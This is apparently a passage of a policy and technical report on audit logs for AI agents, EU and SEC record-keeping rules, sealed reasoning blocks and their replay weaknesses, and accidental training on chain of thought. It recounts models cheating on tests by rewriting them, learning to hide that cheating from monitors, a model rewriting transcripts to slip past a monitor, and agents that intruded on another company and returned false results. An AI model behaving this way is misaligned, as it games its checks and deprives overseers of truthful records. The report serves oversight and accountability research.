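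The recorder is better placed in a separate gateway that every tool call must pass through. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking permissions at the same point, for each call as it happens, instead of giving an agent broad access at the start. If the gateway also holds the passwords, an agent that bypasses it can't log in to most services. The gateway can then both enforce the rules and record what happened, although a single flaw in it would defeat both functions.

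### The action that leaves no entry

Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. An auditor can show that an entry is intact by comparing it with its hash, but showing that a log is complete would require comparing it with everything the agent did, and there may be no other record of that.

An agent might write a script today that the computer's scheduler runs tonight. The recorder logs the agent saving the script but may log nothing the script does. Pirch and colleagues faced a similar problem in their experiment. They monitored the agents from inside the operating system's kernel, well out of the agents' reach, but a monitor attached to one program can miss other programs which that program starts. Programs inside containers are especially easy to miss because a different program launches them. The researchers had to extend the monitor to cover both cases,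 even though they knew exactly which agents they were watching.

*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, recommends numbered receipts with a marker at the end. An auditor who receives receipts 0 and 2 can then tell that receipt 1 is missing. This exposes the removal of a numbered entry, but not an action that bypassed the recorder, because that action was never numbered.

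An attestation from the gateway would provide more assurance. A trusted chip could confirm that the gateway was running the published software, so outsiders would not have to rely on the operator's word that nobody had disabled the recording. Attestation would still not prove that the agent could reach outside systems only through the gateway. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave attestation for future work.

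The most practical check is probably to compare the agent's log with records that somebody else keeps for other reasons. A database usually has its own log of deletions, a bank lists payments, and a cloud provider bills for machines. If the database's log shows a deletion that is missing from the agent's log, the agent's log is incomplete. This check can cover only actions that touched a system with its own records, but those include many of the actions likely to cause a dispute.

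### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems. These are mainly systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring or policing, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that maintains a company's databases would normally fall outside this category, even if it could do serious damage.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider and the user monitor it. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists specific contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The appliedAI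 Institute points out that the Act doesn't specify which data other systems must record.

Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, have the same minimum under Article 26(6), according to *Record-Keeping*, a compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP.

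These duties do not apply yet. In 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. One reason was that technical standards were missing, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

### Does a log have to be tamper-evident?

Article 12 doesn't mention tampering, and Bindschaedler and colleagues read it as leaving the choice of protection open. The Futurium post disagrees, arguing that the records matter only when an outsider has to rely on them, perhaps in a dispute eighteen months later, when the operator's own account of its conduct is in doubt. On this view, the Act requires a record that an outsider can verify, even though the text explicitly requires only a log.

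This is good advice about evidence, but it goes well beyond the law's wording. The purposes listed in Article 12 are mostly forms of monitoring, which only requires logs that the provider itself trusts. The post's author also promotes a free tool that produces such verifiable records. The eighteen-month example shows a different weakness in the law, since a company that kept its logs for the minimum period could lawfully have deleted them a year earlier.

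*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, instead criticises what typical logs record. It argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible or from people not exercising oversight, and that a list of inputs, outputs and errors won't reveal either problem. The flight recorder's approval and delegation fields would supply some of the missing information, such as whether a manager clicked "approve", but they wouldn't show whether the manager had read the question.

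Technical standards may settle in practice what the law requires of audit trails. Once the EU formally adopts a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the AI Act. The Commission requested the standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, but the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management.

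Two logging standards were still in preparation in June 2026. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, had just gone out for comment. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical foundation and prEN 18229-1 connects it to the Act. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the European standard's publication date, about six months before the first duties apply.

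The May 2026 draft of the European standard, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a clause on "Log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy", but it is less clear what that protection will involve. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of earlier drafts by the German electrical engineering association, describes secure storage, backups and rules on who may read, write or delete logs. Under such rules, the company itself decides who has access, and the summary doesn't mention hashes, signatures or any other way for an outsider to detect tampering.

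To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that if the response to a draft standard is positive, they can skip the final vote and leave comments for the next version. Critics of the logging standard may therefore find it hard to change the first edition. If it is published this way without requiring tamper evidence, a company could benefit from the presumption of conformity with a log it can rewrite undetected.

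### Why the SEC stopped insisting on unalterable storage

US securities regulation has a longer history with the choice between tamper evidence and tamper resistance. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tells brokers how to preserve their records. From 1997 it required tamper resistance for electronic records. Brokers had to keep them on storage that nobody could rewrite or erase, which at the time often meant optical disks, as the National Law Review recounts.

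In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative that lets brokers use a system that allows changes, if it can re-create the original of any record that someone alters, overwrites or erases. According to Forvis Mazars (2022), the system must keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail that shows every change and deletion, when it happened and who made it.

The SEC amended Rule 17a-4 for largely practical reasons. Dechert's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022) reports the SEC's observation that many brokers do business on systems they update constantly. Such a system can't also be unalterable, so a broker could end up running a second one purely for compliance. The SEC wanted to bring the rule closer to how firms keep records while still protecting the authenticity of the originals.

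A hash chain alone cannot satisfy the alternative, because the broker must also be able to produce the earlier version. Late discovery is also easier to tolerate in this field than in many others. If an examiner finds a falsified trade record a year later, the SEC can still fine the broker, customers can recover money, and the other party to the trade may have its own record of it. Brokers must keep their core records for at least six years, according to FINRA's *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations*, so examiners have years to find a falsified one.

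The audit trail still has to be tamper-resistant, because an administrator who could edit both a record and its trail could show the examiner a consistent forgery.

The SEC's main reason doesn't apply well to AI agents. A customer's account changes every day for legitimate reasons, but nobody has a business reason to edit an agent's record of its past actions. A regulator could require append-only storage for such records without forcing companies to run two systems. The requirement to keep earlier versions is more useful for things that do change legitimately, such as an agent's instructions, memory and permissions.

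### Reporting an incident in 72 hours or 15 days

Logs usually reach a regulator only after somebody reports a problem. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large AI developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California's SB 53, already in force, gives them 15 days. Both periods start when the developer discovers the incident, so neither limits how long an incident can go unnoticed.

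OpenAI's first alert, on 27 June 2026, shows how much the difference between a 72-hour and a 15-day reporting deadline could matter. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before agents ran their first command at Hugging Face, and a 15-day deadline on 12 July, the day after that command. OpenAI would probably have reported nothing by either date, since its staff saw no need even to stop the test, and it is doubtful that either law would have treated the agents' conduct at that stage as a critical incident. By the time of the alert on 19 July, the intrusion at Hugging Face had been over for almost six days.

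A report within 72 hours is therefore unlikely to stop an agent that spreads in hours, but it can limit later damage. Other companies can cancel stolen passwords, developers can look for the same behaviour in their own models, and the regulator can order everyone involved to keep their logs. A report after 15 days comes too late for some of this, but well within a six-month retention period.

The longer deadline allows a better report. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days after it had cut the agents off, when it did not yet know who was responsible. It published its full reconstruction 11 days after that. The two deadlines would suit those two documents, and a regulator could reasonably ask for both. If the early report included hashes of the relevant logs, the developer could not edit those logs undetected while writing the full report.

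### Deletion duties and permanent logs

An agent's log can contain customers' names, messages and medical details. European data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have such data erased in many circumstances, which is hard to reconcile with a log designed to make erasure detectable. Article 19 of the AI Act addresses this conflict by letting data protection law change the six-month minimum for keeping logs.

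The flight recorder stores contents separately from hashes, and the blockchain holds only root hashes, never personal data. The operator can therefore make an entry unreadable by destroying its decryption key. This leaves the hashes unchanged, so an auditor can still confirm that the rest of the log is intact.

The operator derives each entry's key from a key for the whole epoch, so Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that deleting the entry's key alone achieves nothing. The operator also derives every epoch key from one master secret. To erase one customer's entry for good, it would therefore have to destroy the entry's key, the epoch key and the master secret, after saving the keys it still needs in some other form. Independent random keys would take more storage but would make deletion much simpler.

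Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this kind of erasure satisfies the GDPR. The log still shows the time and tool for each action, which may be enough to identify someone. The remaining hash is also a risk if the contents were short and predictable, since anyone who has it can test guesses against it. Mixing a random value into the contents before hashing, and deleting that value along with the contents, would prevent this.

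A dishonest company could also destroy the key to an incriminating entry and claim that a customer had asked for the erasure. An auditor would see that the contents were gone but could not tell whether the reason was genuine. The SEC's audit trail suggests a partial answer, which is to log each deletion with its time, reason and the person who ordered it. The company should also suspend deletions as soon as it discovers an incident, because a customer may well want to erase the entries the company most needs to keep.

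## Sealed chain-of-thought records

Bindschaedler and colleagues left the chain of thought out of their flight recorder, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it. Customers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google usually couldn't log it in readable form, because these companies encrypt the model's full reasoning before sending it to the customer's program. The program must return the encrypted text unchanged when the model has to use it again. The text carries a seal that exposes any edit, so many businesses already hold tamper-evident records of an AI system's reasoning, though they can't read them.

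### Why the customer carries the reasoning

An AI agent usually works in steps. The model calls a tool, the customer's program runs it, and the model continues with the result. To continue sensibly, the model needs the reasoning that led to the call. The provider could store that reasoning between steps, but many customers use an API that doesn't store the conversation, so their programs resend all of it with every request. OpenAI, for example, offers encrypted reasoning that customers can resend if they have turned storage off or belong to its zero-data-retention programme.

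Encryption hides the reasoning from the customer, mainly because competitors could use it to train their own models and because it may contain material the model would leave out of an answer. The seal stops the customer from passing off false reasoning as the model's own. Without the seal, false reasoning could steer what the model does next, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026).

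### One exchange

Anthropic calls its sealed record a thinking block. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, uses the example of a user who asks about the weather in Paris:

1. The customer's program sends the question, along with a list of tools that Anthropic's model, Claude, may use.
2. Claude reasons and then requests the weather tool. The API returns this request with a thinking block, which has two main fields. One is for readable text and holds a summary of the reasoning or nothing at all. The other, called the signature, holds the full reasoning in encrypted form.
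3. The program runs the tool, gets "20°C, sunny", and sends this back with the rest of the conversation, including the block.
4. The API checks the block, decrypts the reasoning and gives it to Claude, which answers the user. If somebody has changed the encrypted text, the check fails and the API returns an error.

The seal both reveals tampering and keeps an altered block from reaching the model. It easily passes the timing test from nuclear safeguards because the check always comes before the harm.

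The API can detect damage to a sealed block only when somebody sends the block back, so if a company damages a block in its own archive, the damage may never be discovered. The seal also does little against deletion. A program must return the blocks that belong to an unfinished tool request, but it may otherwise leave out earlier blocks, as long as it doesn't remove one from between two that it keeps.

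Google's equivalent is the thought signature, an encrypted representation of the model's reasoning. *Thought signatures* gives the example of a user who wants to check a flight and book a taxi if it is delayed. Looking up the flight produces one signature, and booking the taxi produces another. The program has to return both with the taxi company's reply, and Gemini 3 models reject the request if either is missing. Once the user sends a new message, the API stops checking earlier signatures. The signature is optional for plain text answers, though leaving it out may make the model's later answers worse.

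Google also documents placeholder values that let developers skip the signature check when they bring in a conversation from another company's model. It strongly discourages using them, but their existence suggests that the check mostly serves to keep the model working well. An auditor could not assume that every tool call in a complete-looking Gemini history had a genuine signature.

### A genuine block in the wrong conversation

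The cryptographer Matthew Green discovered these seals through an error message about a signature in a thinking block, and spent a weekend testing them. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Green, 2026) reports that any change to the encrypted part of an Anthropic or OpenAI block produced an error. Green could not read the blocks or swap parts between them.

Both companies' APIs did accept old, unmodified blocks out of order, in different conversations and even in different customers' accounts. OpenAI's also accepted blocks from one model in a conversation with another. Green concluded that each company was probably using a single key to seal every customer's reasoning.

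An API might accept a misplaced block even if the model ignores it, and Green usually saw no effect. But in one test, a model evidently read the block. It had reasoned about a social security number in one account, and when Green moved the block to a new conversation in another account, the same number appeared in the answer unprompted.

The seal worked as designed in all these cases. It showed that a provider's model had produced the reasoning and that nobody had changed it since, but not which conversation the reasoning belonged to.

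That gap could mislead an investigator. Suppose an agent reasons on Monday, during a test, that its user has approved deleting a practice database. On Tuesday the same agent deletes the live database without approval. If somebody moves Monday's block into Tuesday's record, the provider can later open it and find genuine, unaltered reasoning that appears to show the user agreed. Paper records have the same weakness, because a real signature page stapled to a different contract will still pass a handwriting test.

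Green reported the findings to both companies. OpenAI could not reproduce them, and Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications in replayed blocks, though it might warn developers in its documentation. Green thought Anthropic's decision was reasonable but still advised both companies to make blocks unusable outside their own session and account, since it is better to fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them. In August 2026 Panfilov and colleagues showed that people could recover hidden reasoning by exploiting the portability of blocks, including private details in transcripts that other users had published. They had told the providers beforehand, and by then their methods no longer worked.

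### Tying a block to its place

The obvious repair is to put the context under the seal along with the content. Panfilov and colleagues propose that each new block carry a link computed like this:

link = H(user, session, H(previous reasoning, salt₂), salt₁)

H is a hash function, and the salts are extra values mixed into the hashes. The API would refuse a block if the user, session or earlier reasoning did not match. This is the same hash chain with the customer's identity added. As written, the formula covers only the model's earlier reasoning, so a customer could still change a message or tool result between two blocks. Elsewhere in the paper, Panfilov and colleagues suggest hashing the whole preceding conversation, which would prevent this.

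Customers have good reasons to change a conversation. They shorten long ones by replacing old messages with a summary, branch one conversation into two, or switch to a cheaper model halfway through. A strict chain would treat all of these changes as tampering. In most cases, Panfilov and colleagues therefore settle for the weaker guarantee that the surviving blocks are in their original order. They suggest a Merkle tree for checking that a particular stretch is complete.

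They also suggest that an API should never accept the same block twice. Taken literally, this can't work with an API that has no memory, because the customer's program resends every old block with each request. Even a conversation with no tampering would fail at its third message.

Anthropic has since adopted a version of the stricter approach, which it calls preserved thinking. The API now checks that a block comes back with the same standing instructions, tool list and earlier messages that the model had when it produced the block. If a developer corrects a typo in the third message, every block after that message fails the check.

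Coverage depends on the model and the age of the account. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* with its *Release notes* (2026). Mythos 5.2 has the same abilities as Fable 5.2 but is available only to organisations that Anthropic has verified.

| Model | Accounts whose conversations the API checks | Does a block work in an unrelated account? |
|---|---|---|
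| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | All, since their launch on 9 November 2026 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Those created on or after 31 August 2026 | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Those created on or after 31 August 2026 | Yes |

A company that opened its account in July 2026 can therefore still edit the conversation around an Opus 5.5 block, while one that joined in September can't. Accounts in the same parent organisation count as linked and can read each other's blocks.

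The API sometimes removes a misplaced block and processes the request instead of refusing it. Developers can choose this behavior for blocks affected by a change in the conversation. When a block comes from an unrelated account, or from a model whose reasoning the current one can't read, the API always removes it without raising an error. *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation, explains that the response lists any blocks the API dropped. Removal is still good prevention, because the model doesn't see the reasoning, but it is weaker evidence than an error, since a program that ignores the list will continue as usual.

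The full check still has two gaps. It covers only what came before a block, so it misses an edit to the latest answer if no block follows it yet. When the model next reasons, the API ties the new block to the edited version. The check also can't verify that a tool result was true when it first arrived, so it would accept a false report of snow in Paris, as OpenAI's recorder accepted its agents' false results in July.

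### Whom the seal serves

Anthropic's stated purpose for preserved thinking is to hinder unauthorized distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), not to support oversight. Anthropic says editing earlier parts of a conversation is a common technique in distillation campaigns. It applied the rule to new accounts first because it sees most of the abuse there. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers that spread their traffic over large networks of fraudulent accounts, and these resellers need new accounts whenever Anthropic bans old ones. A rule meant for oversight would more naturally have started with the customers who run the most consequential agents, many of whom have probably had accounts for years.

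Tying blocks to an account also helps protect privacy. A thinking block may contain a password or home address that the customer can't see when reviewing a transcript, and the restriction makes a leaked transcript less dangerous. Anthropic advises developers who remove a secret from a conversation to delete every thinking block after the point where the secret first appeared. This is sensible, but it can remove most of the reasoning from the record.

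Customers get little direct benefit as overseers of the model. They can read only a summary, which a different model writes, and on most recent Claude models even that is off by default. Panfilov and colleagues found a considerable number of summaries that misdescribed the reasoning. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 appeared to work its way through a geometry problem. The recovered reasoning began by recognising the problem from a well-known competition and stating the correct answer, before any calculation. They give no rate for such cases, and they can't be sure that the text they recovered matches the original word for word. A customer who sees only the summary can't check either way. (Whether the full reasoning was truthful when the model wrote it is a separate problem.)

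An older arrangement hid less of the model's reasoning, but the hidden passages were the ones an overseer would most want to read. AWS's *Thinking encryption* explains that when Anthropic's safety systems flagged part of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning, that part came back as an encrypted block with no readable text.

Outside auditors are in a worse position than customers. An auditor who collects a company's agent logs after an accident can use the size of the sealed blocks to estimate roughly how much the model reasoned, because longer reasoning makes a longer block. But the auditor can't read the blocks or confirm that they are genuine. Green's tests suggest that the field Anthropic calls a signature doesn't contain a true digital signature and that the seal relies on a secret key, which Anthropic could also use to forge blocks. The blocks can therefore protect Anthropic against a dishonest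 customer, but an auditor can't use them to prove anything against Anthropic.

The customer holds the sealed record and the provider holds the key, so neither can easily destroy or rewrite the record alone. Anthropic requires 30 days' data retention for Fable 5.2, and if it deletes its copy after that, the customer's sealed copy may be the only full record of the model's reasoning. A regulator could ask the customer for that copy and order Anthropic to open it.

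The regulator would then have to trust Anthropic's account of the contents. A provider could remove most of that doubt with little effort by computing a hash from the reasoning and a secret random value, and sending it in readable form with each block. The hash would reveal nothing at the time, but if the provider later had to disclose the reasoning and the random value, anyone could check them against it. To mislead an investigator, a provider would have to prepare the false version before it knew there would be an investigation.

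Some proposed security fixes would hinder investigators. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that providers retire the keys for all blocks created before the repair. This would protect people who published those blocks, but it would make every archived block from that period permanently unreadable. They suggest that companies with archives could first have their blocks resealed under the new scheme. Their most thorough proposal is to keep the reasoning on the provider's servers and give the customer only a random reference number. Nobody could then misuse a block, but the customer would have nothing to preserve, and the record would last only as long as the provider chose to keep it.

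Providers could also stop encrypting their models' reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues argue that hidden reasoning lets a model think about dangerous material without showing it to the user and protects the provider's investment, but that open reasoning would let millions of users notice problems a small safety team might miss. As a compromise, they suggest that providers consider opening the reasoning of older models that are no longer at the frontier. This would lose some of the protection against misuse, but it would give outsiders real records to study, and the commercial case for secrecy is weakest for models that competitors have already surpassed.

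### Can a model tell that its reasoning has changed?

Models with published weights have no such seal. Anyone who runs one can replace its reasoning with any text and let it continue from there. If models could detect edits to their own reasoning, overseers might not need cryptography, at least for honest models.

*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh et al., 2026) tested this on four open models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a large version of Qwen3. The models worked on graduate-level science questions, a mixed set of harder exam questions, and math competition problems. The researchers warned each model that somebody might have modified its reasoning and asked whether anybody had. They had changed half of the reasoning records, so a model that guessed would be right 50% of the time.

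Most results were only modestly better than chance, and many were statistically indistinguishable from it. In one drastic change, the researchers deleted the entire second half of the reasoning, and in another they replaced all of it with a different model's reasoning about the same question. In preliminary tests without the warning, models did no better than chance and didn't remark on either change.

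Models were no better at detecting changes to reasoning when they could comment while still reasoning than when they judged a finished record. They were about as good at detecting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own. Napa and colleagues infer that models detect edits by picking up on something odd in the text, and that they have no special memory of having written it.

In a further test the researchers changed a single step in every record, told the model what kind of change they had made, and asked where it was. On the mixed exam questions the success rates were:

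| Change to one step | Models that did worst and best |
|---|---|
| Deleted | Low single digits for all four |
| Paraphrased | Low single digits for all four |
| Irrelevant sentence inserted | 42.5% (GPT-OSS-120B) to 89.5% (Qwen3) |

The inserted sentence was about the Amazon rainforest, which stands out in the middle of a chemistry problem. A competent forger would instead insert a sentence that is on topic but doesn't follow from the step before. When tested on insertions of that kind, models asked whether anything had changed did worse than chance.

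In one of the few successes, Kimi K2.5 located a deleted step because the reasoning went through the answer options in order but jumped from G to I. Such clues exist only when the reasoning follows a regular pattern and the forger doesn't repair the gap.

The experiment included only 30 mathematics problems, so a model that guessed could easily score anywhere from about 32% to 68% on them. Each model judged each record once, with no training for the task, and the experiment did not test human investigators. Still, an overseer who has only the text of a chain of thought should assume that a competent edit will go undetected, and should keep a hash of the original somewhere safe.

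Napa and colleagues expect that the best commercial models would do better, but they could not test this because those models' APIs don't let customers supply the reasoning. The same restriction prevents outsiders from running a common safety test without the provider's help. In this test, researchers change a step in a model's reasoning to see whether its answer changes too. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have been relying on that step.

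## Reasoning records changed by training

A hash or a seal protects a chain of thought only after the model has written it. If training has already taught the model to leave out its real intentions, even an unaltered record will mislead readers. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had accidentally trained models in a way that could have this effect.

### How a grader can teach concealment

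Developers train reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and a grader, which may be a program or another AI model, scores the attempt. Training then makes the text of high-scoring attempts more likely, including the reasoning that led to them. If the grader sees only the finished work, writing down a plan to cheat doesn't lower the model's score.

Now suppose the grader also sees the reasoning and gives no reward when the reasoning mentions cheating. On a hard programming task, an honest attempt might succeed one time in ten, while a cheat always passes. Honest work earns 0.1 on average, openly planned cheating earns 0, and cheating without mentioning it earns 1. Once the model happens to try silent cheating, training will strongly reinforce it, even if the model had no prior wish to deceive. The penalty works as intended only if silent cheating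 is difficult, for example because the cheat is so complicated that the model has to work it out in writing.

### The 2025 experiment

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025). They first measured how much candid reasoning helped a monitor catch cheating. A frontier model in training had found two tricks that worked on nearly all its programming tasks: quitting before all the tests had run, and raising an error that made the tests skip. The monitor, a weaker model called GPT-4o, caught 60% of these cases when it saw only the model's actions and answers, and 95% when it could also read the chain of thought.

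They then trained a less advanced model on similar tasks. They told it not to edit the tests but didn't prevent it from doing so. They counted an attempt as cheating if the code passed the tests with the model's edits but failed the original tests.

In the first run, the reward depended only on passing. The model cheated increasingly often, and by halfway through training GPT-4o could catch almost every case from the reasoning alone. In the second run, the reward also depended on not being flagged as suspicious by GPT-4o. The model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less, but still cheated at a significant rate, and GPT-4o caught almost none of it. In a typical case, the model reasoned about possible fixes and which files to inspect, then rewrote a test so that it would pass.

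Early in training, the penalty only helped. The researchers noticed the later change because they had built tasks where a simple program could detect cheating. A developer without such a program would have seen the alarms stop and might have concluded that the model had become honest. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest not penalizing the chain of thought, even if that means a slightly weaker or more expensive model.

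GPT-4o read only the model's reasoning in this part of the experiment, and the cheats were simple enough that the model didn't need to plan them in writing. A monitor that also saw the model's actions would have had a much better chance of noticing a rewritten test.

In 2026 Anthropic ran a related test on one of its own monitors, which looks for cheating during training. It asked its model Claude Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts that the monitor reliably flagged so that the cheating was less noticeable. After one rewrite, the monitor still detected every kind of cheat often enough to treat it as a severe issue. With up to 50 edits and access to the monitor's reasoning, Mythos Preview got about 40% of the transcripts below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train models against this monitor. A model trained against a monitor would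 get far more than 50 tries.

Other work suggests that concealment can arise even when no grader sees the reasoning. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports that a monitor's accuracy dropped sharply on mathematics problems and formal proofs even when the reward depended only on the task. Adding pressure from the monitor made the drop faster and larger. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat. One model was trained with a common penalty that keeps its writing close to what it produced before training, and its reasoning didn't match its behaviour. The model trained without the penalty reasoned openly. One run of each kind is weak evidence, but it suggests that hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough.

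### Anthropic's exposures

In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its published safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.5, saying it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. In April 2026 it disclosed that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the code that computes rewards in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes (individual attempts at a task). The error affected training on operating a computer through its screen, training on office work, and a small part of the science and mathematics training.

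The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 had come out in February, about two months before the public learned of the error. Anthropic was also already using Mythos Preview widely inside the company.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two other incidents. Graders saw Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this. A separate error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic disclosed that error when it released the model, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should then have changed its procedures enough to prevent another.

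Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gave new estimates and added later models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company's admission that it had earlier believed almost all the leaks were gone, but then found more through further analysis. The right-hand column below is calculated from the new estimates.

| Model | Exposed episodes (August estimate) | Chance that 100 random episodes include an exposed one |
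|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | Over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |

Anthropic describes the estimates as lower bounds. The estimates show that the 8% figure does not fit Opus 4.6, although some accounts apply it to all three of the first models.

The right-hand column matters for Redwood's main criticism, that the error would have taken little work to find. Redwood suggests that somebody could have read exactly what the grader received in 100 random episodes. In what it calls wild speculation, it guesses that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours, and that a process to catch such errors before training would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

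The check would almost certainly have worked for Mythos Preview. For Opus 4.6, if the August estimate is right, it would have missed the leak about four times in five, and a 95% chance of catching it would have required about 1,500 episodes. But because the error Anthropic described in April was confined to particular kinds of task, reading a few episodes from every training environment would have been a much better check than sampling at random.

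Redwood doesn't regard the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work, since Anthropic was not relying heavily on readable reasoning in its case that Mythos Preview was safe. Redwood worries more that companies will soon hand much of AI development to AI systems, which may overlook such errors or even exploit them. In its August report, Anthropic conceded much of this criticism by listing the leaks among its safety process failures. According to a news item on Webull, an online trading platform, new controls are meant to bring the share of exposed episodes below 0.1%, which could still leave nearly 1,000 in every million.

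### Did the exposure damage Claude's reasoning records?

Anthropic's tests in April had mixed results. In one, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved the problems just as well. This suggests that it wasn't hiding useful information in its choice of words, at least in mathematics.

In another test, SHADE-Arena, a model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Earlier models had almost never succeeded while writing long chains of thought, but Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. On a similar private test, it did about as well as Claude Opus. Anthropic concluded that the exposure had plausibly made the model somewhat better at keeping secrets, but did not know whether it had.

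By August, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had become more pessimistic and believed that the leaks had substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview's reasoning, meaning how well a monitor can use the reasoning to detect misconduct. It cited a SHADE-Arena result, though it had no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful. Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors, so that result alone can't show how much of the change came from the leaks.

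Tools that inspect a model's internal activity can reveal some of what the model leaves out of its chain of thought. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that, in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, such tools indicated that Mythos Preview suspected a test but did not write this down. The leaks may not be the cause, but an investigator with only the chain of thought would have missed those suspicions.

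### OpenAI's exposures

OpenAI built an automated system to detect training on the chain of thought and found cases of it when scanning past training runs. The scan came too late to protect those runs, and some of the models were already public. OpenAI described the problem in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* and gave Redwood Research an early draft. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that the graders were language models that read transcripts, including the reasoning. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking; for the latter, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of attempts.

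Redwood had earlier praised OpenAI for seemingly preventing graders from seeing its models' reasoning during training, partly because the models wrote so openly about their intentions to misbehave. Evidently, models can reason this openly even when graders have seen their reasoning.

OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability. To check whether the reasoning had influenced the scores, OpenAI compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that could not. They agreed about as often as two graders that could not read the reasoning but had slightly different instructions. OpenAI also measured monitorability over the affected stages of training and found that it stayed fairly constant. It repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

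OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning. All but one affected more samples than the accidental exposure of any released model had, but the pressure did not change the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded.

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. It judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models. Its remaining concern is about statements that are rare but important.

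Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the attempts that the faulty grader scored, and the grader had marked down only those. The penalty would affect about 15 attempts in every million (Redwood's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error). The effect could easily be too small to show up in the comparison of graders, because even two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time. The monitorability score might not change either, since the rest of the reasoning would be as informative as before. The model could still have learned never to mention the goal.

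Whether such weak pressure is enough to reduce monitorability depends on the scale of training, which OpenAI keeps secret. Redwood guesses that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens. If the reasoning had influenced the faulty grader 1% of the time, up to 1.5 billion tokens would have been affected, plausibly more than in almost any published experiment on how quickly monitorability declines.

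Redwood puts the chance that training suppressed evidence of this kind at around 3%. It thinks that even then, the reasoning would probably reveal an actual attempt to cause harm, so monitors could still do much of their job. But they would lose early evidence that the model had bad goals, which is what a developer would most want before training a successor.

OpenAI updated its post in response to Redwood's comments, answering the most important questions. Staff also told Redwood that they considered the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood was satisfied, assuming OpenAI was reporting in good faith, but said the post would not convince a reader who suspected the company of reporting evidence selectively. A regulator might well have to start from that suspicion. It would need to know how much training was affected and the average effect on rewards, and ideally it would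 have access to the transcripts.

### Finding a leak before release

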